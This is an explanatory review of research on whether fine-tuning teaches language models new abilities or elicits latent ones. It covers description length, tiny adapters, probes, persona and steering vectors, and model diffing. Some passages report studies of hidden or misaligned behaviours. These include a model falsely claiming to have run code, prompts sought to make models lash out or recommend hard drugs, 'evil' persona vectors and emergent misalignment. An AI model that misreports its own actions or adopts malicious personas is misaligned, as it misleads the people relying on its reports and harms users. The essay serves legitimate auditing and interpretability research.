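Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on label i before training on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss per label on new examples. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

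Suppose two models each train on 1,000 labels, and both start with a loss of 2.0 bits per label and finish at 0.2. The first model's loss reaches 0.2 within 10 examples. Only those ten labels have a loss above the final level, by at most 1.8 bits each, so the model has absorbed at most about 18 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 1.1 bits per label, which is 0.9 above the final level, so it has absorbed about 900 bits. The second model therefore needed at least fifty times as much information as the first to achieve the same drop in loss.

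Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls steadily, because later examples have little to add. In teaching it may rise first. They illustrate this with a task made up of K separate concepts, where one example is enough to learn a concept but says nothing about the others. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits on each example of it, then on average

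EDL/n ≈ (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1.8 bits, this gives 0.08 bits per example for a training set of 10 examples, a peak of 0.54 for about 179, and 0.18 for 1,000. A small training set helps little on the test because most test questions involve concepts it left out.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested these ideas on tasks including arithmetic, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example produced a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

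The most convincing check is to change what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, a task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation and required 10 to 100 times less information. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when nothing the model could learn would generalize to new examples.

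### What can distort the count

Many tasks require a model to learn a format as well as an ability. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", those words add to a base model's loss until it learns to expect them, which takes only a few examples. This early drop in loss can look like elicitation even when the model still has to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. That works for mathematics but is little use for testing a chat assistant's manner, because format is much of that behavior.

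A single example can also carry more information than it seems to. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, but a surprising one can carry more. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, only one of which gives "yes" for a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so if "yes" is correct, the label carries three bits and identifies the rule that applies to every later question.

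Donoway and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain how elicitation can succeed with almost no data. A correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of response the task requires. The number of examples is therefore a poor substitute for the number of bits.

A behavior that rarely comes up can have a low EDL even if it is entirely new, because EDL depends on average performance across the test data. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs adds only about 0.01 bits per example. An auditor worried about misconduct under unusual conditions would have to test under those conditions specifically.

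Batch size also affects the result, because models usually train on several examples at once and the formula counts the bits for the whole batch before the update. With batches of 64, the first batch in the earlier example would add 64 × 1.8, or about 115 bits, even if one example would have been enough. The learning rate and other settings matter too, so comparisons should hold them fixed. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning behind most of the dispute about mathematical reasoning.

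### Training a handful of numbers

Another way to limit the information that training adds is to train very few parameters, since each can hold only so many bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, with the rest fixed, recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pretrained model scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 60%.

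A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters and recovery across several task types, model sizes and model families. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about a tenth of what the URIAL prompt could carry. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller changes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA. It builds on LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction, or adapter, for each. TinyLoRA replaces a matrix W with

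W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the matrix itself and represent the directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which every layer can share, so a single number can change the whole network.

Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 208 bits, and choosing the best of seven learning rates adds fewer than three more. This total is far too small to contain a method for solving word problems.

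The 15-point gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model had to learn. For a second experiment, Morris and colleagues quote a score of 88.2% for the same model before training, under another group's evaluation setup. Training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from adapting to the prompt or answer format. The second experiment also covered harder benchmarks, and the table gives averages over all six benchmarks.

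| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of full gain | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 0% | 37.2 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | not reported | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the only base model of the two, and it is specialized for mathematics. It needed more parameters to recover the same share of the gain, but the 392 it needed take up less than two kilobytes at 32 bits each.

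Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale, and suggested that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the ability was still latent, but it may be narrower than a general ability to reason.

The training method made a large difference. With 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on GSM8K and reinforcement learning reached 91%. With 120 parameters, they reached 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues argue that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per response, which concerns whether the response succeeded. A written solution contains many more bits, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them, including irrelevant choices of wording. So if supervised fine-tuning with a few parameters fails to bring a behavior out, the cause may be the style of the examples.

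At this scale, training doesn't even need gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting of the few trained numbers, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. They tested ten models from four families, including base models. With up to four parameters, the search matched or exceeded the gains from GRPO. When it directly optimized accuracy without random sampling, it overtook GRPO after about 2,000 generated solutions on average in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, while GRPO used 101,000. Since each solution returned only a pass or a fail, the search needed at most about 2,000 bits of feedback. The useful settings must therefore be close to the original weights and fairly easy to find.

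Some tests restrict where training happens rather than how much information it adds. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer of Llama-2 base models, the last step that turns internal activations into token scores, to imitate the chat versions. This recovered all of the chat models' improvement in safety and toxicity, an average of 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA (a test of factual answers) and 58% on grade-school mathematics.

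In one problem about a bakery, the altered model copied the chat model's orderly layout and correctly found the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues take such errors to mean that chat training also adds deeper knowledge. But the roughly 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B's output layer can't affect the computation in earlier layers, so training just a few parameters spread through the network might work better.

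### The shortest program that adapts the model

Prompts, training examples and trained weights can all be compared by the length of the computer program that would contain them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use this measure to make the influential superficial alignment hypothesis more precise. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Supporters had cited small training sets, small adapters and well-chosen prompts as evidence, but had no common scale for comparing them.

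The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that performs at least that well. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that many tasks are very complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. To find short programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three designs. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains trained adapter weights, and the third contains compressed training data and fine-tunes the model when it runs. The third is essentially Alice's message to Bob in the form of a program. The measure of complexity doesn't count standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

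The experiments started from early checkpoints of three base models, taken after the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best very short programs generally used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training data, and the best long ones used adapters.

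Base models often needed much longer programs than their post-trained versions to reach full performance. On GSM8K, Olmo3-7B stopped improving at about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes), and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, at about 50 billion (6.2 gigabytes). For the post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had put much of the necessary information into the weights, so the program didn't have to supply it. The post-training data also included the training sets for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

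The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program seems to have stored a complete fine-tuned model. The largest training set in the experiments was only about 30 million bits, or about 4 megabytes. A program that contained that data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

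The drop in required program length after post-training also doesn't show that the ability was latent, because short programs would work just as well afterward if post-training had taught the model something completely new. The shorter the program the base model needs, the stronger the evidence that the ability was latent.

Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance often keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also treats post-training as elicitation but rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, because post-training now changes much more than style. It cites OpenMathInstruct 2, which showed gains from fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million instructions, as an example of the opposing view that post-training teaches specific skills. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by making the performance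 level part of the definition. Half a kilobyte may be enough to score 72% on a test while 95% requires far more, so both sides can be right about different levels of performance.

### No fixed line between small and large

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a program length below which adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve. Donoway and colleagues come closest to a numerical threshold. In their experiments, small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is close to the teaching figure. The similarity would make sense if teaching fills an adapter to capacity. But Donoway and colleagues have no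 theory that predicts either threshold, and the values may not hold for other tasks or training methods.

A large measured length is weak evidence that the behavior wasn't latent in the base model. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so a measured length is only an upper bound. A large value may reflect a poor search, as SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes suggest, and a prompt of two well-chosen tokens might still bring the behavior out.

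A small change can also be misleading, because some new behaviors are simple. Ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 contain about 166 bits, which about 83 trained parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. A change of that size could in principle make a model end every response with a meaningless phrase it had never seen, which nobody would call latent. A small change is good evidence of latency only if the behavior would be complex to build without the model.

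That complexity is very hard to measure, since it would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without a pretrained model. Randomly initialized networks give a rough substitute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to an untrained Olmo3-7B and never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. Their adaptation methods and data therefore could not have supplied the mathematical ability by themselves.

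Tendencies such as emergent misalignment are harder to assess this way. The instructions "answer like a villain" and "answer like a saint" each take fewer than 100 bits, so very little training could probably bring out either behavior, whatever the base model's tendency.

Comparing the target behavior with other behaviors avoids the need for a fixed threshold. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a random fraction of an adapter's parameters on examples of a behavior, then divided the effect by that of training the full adapter. They first tested models in which they had deliberately hidden behaviors, then ordinary post-trained models. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend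 hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters recovered 64% of the full effect for the false claims and none for the other two behaviors.

Gemma 3 27B is known to express distress in long conversations. In one experiment, training 5% of the adapter brought this out almost fully, while answering in Greek or filling responses with references to birds took at least 25%. In another, distress took 15% to 25%, so the fraction needed for the same behavior varies between experiments. The difference between behaviors showed only at intermediate fractions, because the model learned nothing when Kane and colleagues trained too few parameters and learned all the behaviors when they trained too many. Even 5% of an adapter is far more than 13 parameters, since the smallest standard LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million.

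Gemma can presumably write Greek well, so its slow progress on that control suggests that the method detects tendencies more than abilities. That would make it suitable for testing whether misconduct was already a tendency of the base model. But the controls would have to be about as hard to learn as the misconduct, and Greek, birds and distress may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to what was latent in the base model. Using a second model as the control keeps the training examples the same, though one model may learn faster than another in general.

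## Probes and directions taken from the base model

Training a small part of an adapter can bring out a behavior without showing which of the model's internal features the training acted on. Researchers use probes and steering to look for those features in the base model.

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, often corresponds to a direction in this space. If the base model already has that direction, fine-tuning didn't have to create it.

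To train a probe on a base model, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, for example harmful and harmless requests.
2. Run them through the base model, with its weights frozen, and save the activations at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the property from the activation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·h + b from the activation h and answers "yes" if the result is positive.
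4. Measure its accuracy on new texts.

Computing a steering direction doesn't require a classifier. The experimenter averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean activation with the property − mean activation without it

While the model writes, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to its activations at that layer and checks whether the behavior changes.

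A successful probe shows that the property can be read out of the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering shows that a direction affects behavior, though strong steering may work in a way that ordinary text never would. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether it is necessary, and that a new probe may well find the same information elsewhere in the activations.

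### Probes that learn the property themselves

A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labeling of up to 4,097 examples, including a random one. Testing on new texts removes much of this problem, but a probe may still succeed by memorizing which words go with which label. The probe would then have learned the property from its training data instead of finding it in the base model.

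Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model learned or what the probe memorized. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence. The model can't have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

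A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but much higher on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected accuracy on the real labels. A large probe might therefore find a "latent" property in almost any base model.

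A probe's control has to test for the specific shortcut the probe could take. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to a control task that gives each word only one label, because memorization is then the best strategy, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers still beat it.

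Another approach is to measure how much effort the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the setup in which Alice sends labels to Bob, with the activations in place of the questions and a probe in place of the model that both of them train. Here Alice sends the labels in blocks, the first of them without any compression. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

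L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. If the activations represent the property clearly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks cost little. Unlike excess description length, this total includes the cost of labels that even the final probe can't predict.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer probe, the kind for which accuracy is least informative.

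| ELMo layer | Real labels: accuracy | Random labels: accuracy | Real labels: length | Random labels: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, as one would expect of a layer that represents words without their context. Description length was still shorter for the real labels. At layer 1, accuracy differed by less than six points between the two sets of labels, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits.

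### Which features fine-tuning picks up

Probes can read far more properties from a base model than any one fine-tuning run will use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied which of these properties a fine-tuned model comes to rely on. Their motivating example was BERT, an early pretrained model. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, but after fine-tuning to predict whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words.

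Their explanation was that fine-tuning favors whichever feature is easiest to extract. In each experiment, a target feature determined the correct label and a misleading feature usually accompanied it. They measured the description length of both features before fine-tuning. Then they varied the share of training examples in which the misleading feature appeared without the target feature. These examples give the model evidence against relying on the misleading feature.

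In a synthetic task with sequences of numbers, the misleading feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which took 0.29 kilobits, a small network learned not to rely on the 2 even though only 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contained a 2 without that match.

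Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the less evidence the model needed before it used the target almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, the closest of the three to a modern base model. They note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal. They also measured description length by training the whole model to detect each feature, not a probe on frozen activations, so the result partly reflects how easily the model learns.

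Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negatively if it did not. When the misleading feature never appeared without the target in training, the model earned more reward on test prompts that separated the two features if the target was easier to extract. Harder targets required more training prompts with the misleading feature alone, and for three targets of increasing difficulty, the model stopped being misled only when these made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. The study used small models and one misleading feature at a time, and it excluded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy.

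Probe results also give some indication of how well fine-tuning will work. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) used three probe scores to predict the accuracy of 25 models on six language tasks, with errors roughly 40% to 80% smaller than when random numbers replaced the scores. However, 20 of the 25 models were copies deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text, so the probes may partly have measured the damage. The researchers also chose the combination of three scores that predicted best, from seven probing tasks and twelve layers, which makes a lucky fit more likely.

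A feature's presence in the base model isn't enough to make a behavior latent. Lovering and colleagues suggest that if a feature is not extractable enough after pretraining, fine-tuning may fail to make the model use it. Ease of extraction might also matter for emergent misalignment. Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (be malicious), and the training data may do little to distinguish the two. If "malicious" is the easier feature to extract from the base model, fine-tuning might favor the broad rule. One could test this by comparing the description lengths of the two features before fine-tuning.

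### Character traits early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined when persona vectors, which are steering directions for character traits, first appear. Researchers had developed the method for finding these vectors on chat models, using a system prompt to produce the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted it to base models and applied it to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens of training. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

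Since a base model isn't trained to obey a system prompt, each prompt described a character called Alex and ended with an unfinished sentence about him. For the evil trait, one description says Alex wants to cause suffering, and its opposite says he has a strong ethical compass. The unfinished sentence might say that Alex has found his neighbor's lost wallet. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 prompts for each side of a trait. Another model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only those that scored above 50 on both were used. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, usually at layer 16.

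To test a vector, they gave the model 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character and changed its activations as it wrote:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation in the steered model. For three of the four traits in the pretraining tests, c is 0.5, so the added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is strong steering.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion tokens). The method couldn't produce a vector at earlier checkpoints because the model's continuations were too incoherent or didn't express the trait, so the representations may have formed sooner. The effect of the evil vector had leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humor was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining.

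Two controls at five checkpoints showed that the effect was specific to the vectors. One control was a random direction of the same length, and the other was a vector computed from the same continuations after randomly swapping their positive and negative labels. Both had almost no effect. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as the controls.

The early vectors also steered the finished chat model and the versions after SFT and after DPO, although vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions and mainly changes how strongly the model expresses them. The largest reduction came at the DPO stage. Inherited directions are what one would expect if, as the persona selection account holds, post-training picks out a character that the base model could already simulate.

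The earliest vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final one. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so 0.3 is a real resemblance, but much of the direction changed. The content of the evil continuations also changed somewhat, with sadism becoming more common early in pretraining.

The model also has more than one evil direction at any given time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the evil vector from lines of dialogue and from short stories as well. Any two of the three vectors had a similarity below 0.5, yet each could steer the model in all three kinds of text. It is therefore safer to say that the base model has many directions that make its characters more malicious than to say that training found a single representation of evil.

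In the final base model, the evil vector raised the average score on Alex's situations by 11.2 points, from 1.5 out of 100. The standard deviation of the change was 26.5 points, about what would result if 15% of the continuations became openly malicious and the rest stayed the same. The low unsteered score suggests that the base model, though it could write malice on request, had almost no tendency to attribute it to a character it had no information about. The experiment therefore shows that the base model already had a representation of malice that emergent misalignment could build on, but it gives no sign that the base model was inclined to misbehave.

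The results largely held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 15 of its checkpoints, the earliest at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Vectors worked from that checkpoint onward, but it comes too late in training to confirm the 0.22% figure. The vectors also transferred to the chat version, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it.

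A transfer could fail even if the representation is still there, since some post-trained models may be harder to steer than others. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) measured how well its own honesty-steering method worked at each stage of OLMo-3-7B. In the Instruct models, the method's score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end. In the Think models, which specialize in reasoning, it was 4.2 after SFT, 1.2 after DPO and 6.4 at the end.

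### Steering base models toward the assistant

One can also take a direction from a trained model and add it to the base model, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did for the character of a chat assistant in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three chat models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation when it answers as itself minus its mean activation across the roles. Steering a chat model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to claim a human life story or another identity.

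To find out what the axis represented before post-training, Lu and colleagues added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other traits changed differently in each model, with Gemma's speakers becoming less outgoing and less anxious and Llama's becoming less creative and curious.

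Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant is built mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. This suggests that the assistant's helpfulness was latent in the base model and that its identity as an AI is at least partly new. But the test's sentence openings probably favored human speakers, since people often write "My job is to" about themselves. The test may therefore underestimate how well a base model already represents AI characters.

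The base model also seems to distinguish characters much as the chat model does. Lu and colleagues fed Gemma's base model the responses that its chat version had written in the various roles, and found that the main ways in which activations differed from role to role were nearly identical in the two models. However, as in a likelihood test, the base model was only processing text that the chat model had written.

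### A direction that causes backtracking only after fine-tuning

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try another approach, a behavior called backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the origin of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from a stronger reasoning model.

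Ward and colleagues collected 300 of the distilled model's solutions and had GPT-4o mark where the distilled model backtracked. They then ran both the base and distilled models on these solutions. For each model, they computed the mean activation at layer 10 shortly before the backtracking began and subtracted the mean over the solutions as a whole. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. The resulting directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

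They then added each direction to each model and counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the output. In the distilled model, the direction from the base model produced backtracking about as well as the model's own direction. In the base model, neither direction produced any.

A representation can be latent in the base model even if the behavior it drives in the trained model is not. In a simplified example, suppose that whether the model backtracks depends on a score, u·h, which a later layer computes from the activations h. If u·v = 0 in the base model, adding the direction v to the activations doesn't change the score, however clearly v represents some property of the text. If fine-tuning leaves v unchanged but changes u so that u·v = 2, adding v raises the score by 2, so the existing representation now affects backtracking.

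It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract, perhaps that the current approach isn't working. It is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is active through much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where the model does. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together.

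The direction had a larger effect than any of the controls, which included random noise and directions for other kinds of reasoning steps. But random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" noticeably more often. A model trained to backtrack may do so after many kinds of disturbance, so some of the direction's effect could be a general response to being disturbed. The experiment also covered only one pair of models.

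The negative result applies only to these directions, so it doesn't rule out backtracking in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues used other directions to steer base models toward backtracking. In the token-borrowing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a different base model carried out a useful check after receiving the single word "Wait". Base models may therefore be able to backtrack when something else starts the process, but their own signal of trouble may not start it.

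### Why directions often survive fine-tuning

Some transfer between the two models is to be expected, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes how the model arranges its activations only modestly. For example, a direction that makes the base model's characters ruder will probably still do so after the model is fine-tuned to solve equations. If the two networks had been trained separately from scratch, there would be no reason to expect the same direction to mean the same thing in both, since each would arrange its activations in its own way.

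Successful transfer shows that fine-tuning preserved a direction, but not that fine-tuning used it to produce the new behavior. It would be useful to test directions unrelated to the training as a comparison. If those transfer just as well, the result is little evidence about the behavior in question. This objection applies less to the early persona vectors, because more than 99% of pretraining was still to come when they were extracted, giving the weights far more opportunity to change than fine-tuning does.

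Directions taken from a base model don't always transfer to its post-trained version. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in several base models and their post-trained versions. They computed the truthfulness direction from simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and it transferred well. Factual knowledge also carried over. When they copied the base model's activations for a true statement into the post-trained model as it read a false one, the post-trained model nearly always shifted toward answering "true".

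The refusal directions, by contrast, differed between the two models. The base model's direction had little effect on refusals in the tuned model, while the tuned model's direction did affect refusals in the base model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) later fine-tuned each of three base models in three ways: SFT, SFT with written safety reasoning, and a form of preference optimization. In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods.

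Part of the explanation may be that researchers compute the refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. In a model that refuses harmful requests, this difference reflects both the topic and the decision to refuse. A base model rarely refuses, so the same calculation may mostly capture the topic. If so, adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations would make a request seem more harmful without necessarily triggering a refusal.

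If that is right, refusal is the reverse of backtracking. The base model's later layers can already turn a shift in activations along the tuned model's direction into a refusal, but harmful requests alone don't produce that shift. For backtracking, Llama's base model produces the signal, but the signal doesn't make it backtrack. A probe on the base model could succeed in both cases, and only steering each model with the other's direction would show which part of the behavior was missing.

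## Comparing the internals of the two models

A probe or a steering direction tests for a property that a researcher chose in advance, such as malice or backtracking. In model diffing, researchers instead run the base model and the trained model on the same text and compare their activations to find whatever training changed. If a feature behind a behavior looks new, they can't safely conclude that training created the behavior, because the common methods can make an old feature look new. Nor can they safely conclude that training only brought the behavior out if they find only features that the base model already had, because the methods can miss a new one.

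### From one dictionary to a shared one

Most model diffing relies on sparse autoencoders. They rest on the assumption that a language model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, with each concept as a direction. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions, called features, and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

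Here d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum is close to h while few features are active. Researchers then infer what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

The simplest way to compare two models is to train an autoencoder on one, apply it to both, and see which features become more active. But the autoencoder learns only the features of the model it was trained on.

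Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this problem. A crosscoder trains on both models at once. Both read the same text, and an encoder turns their two activations at a given layer into a single list of feature activations. Each feature has two directions, one for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(base) + b(base)

h_tuned ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(tuned) + b(tuned)

If a concept helps to reconstruct only the tuned model's activations, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

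Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(tuned)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

A feature counts as base-only if its score is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. So a feature is tuned-only if its direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as its direction in the tuned model.

### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues found that many tuned-only features can come from the way the crosscoder is trained rather than from fine-tuning. The original crosscoder keeps the number of active features low by adding a loss penalty proportional to f_j · (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(tuned)‖). This penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

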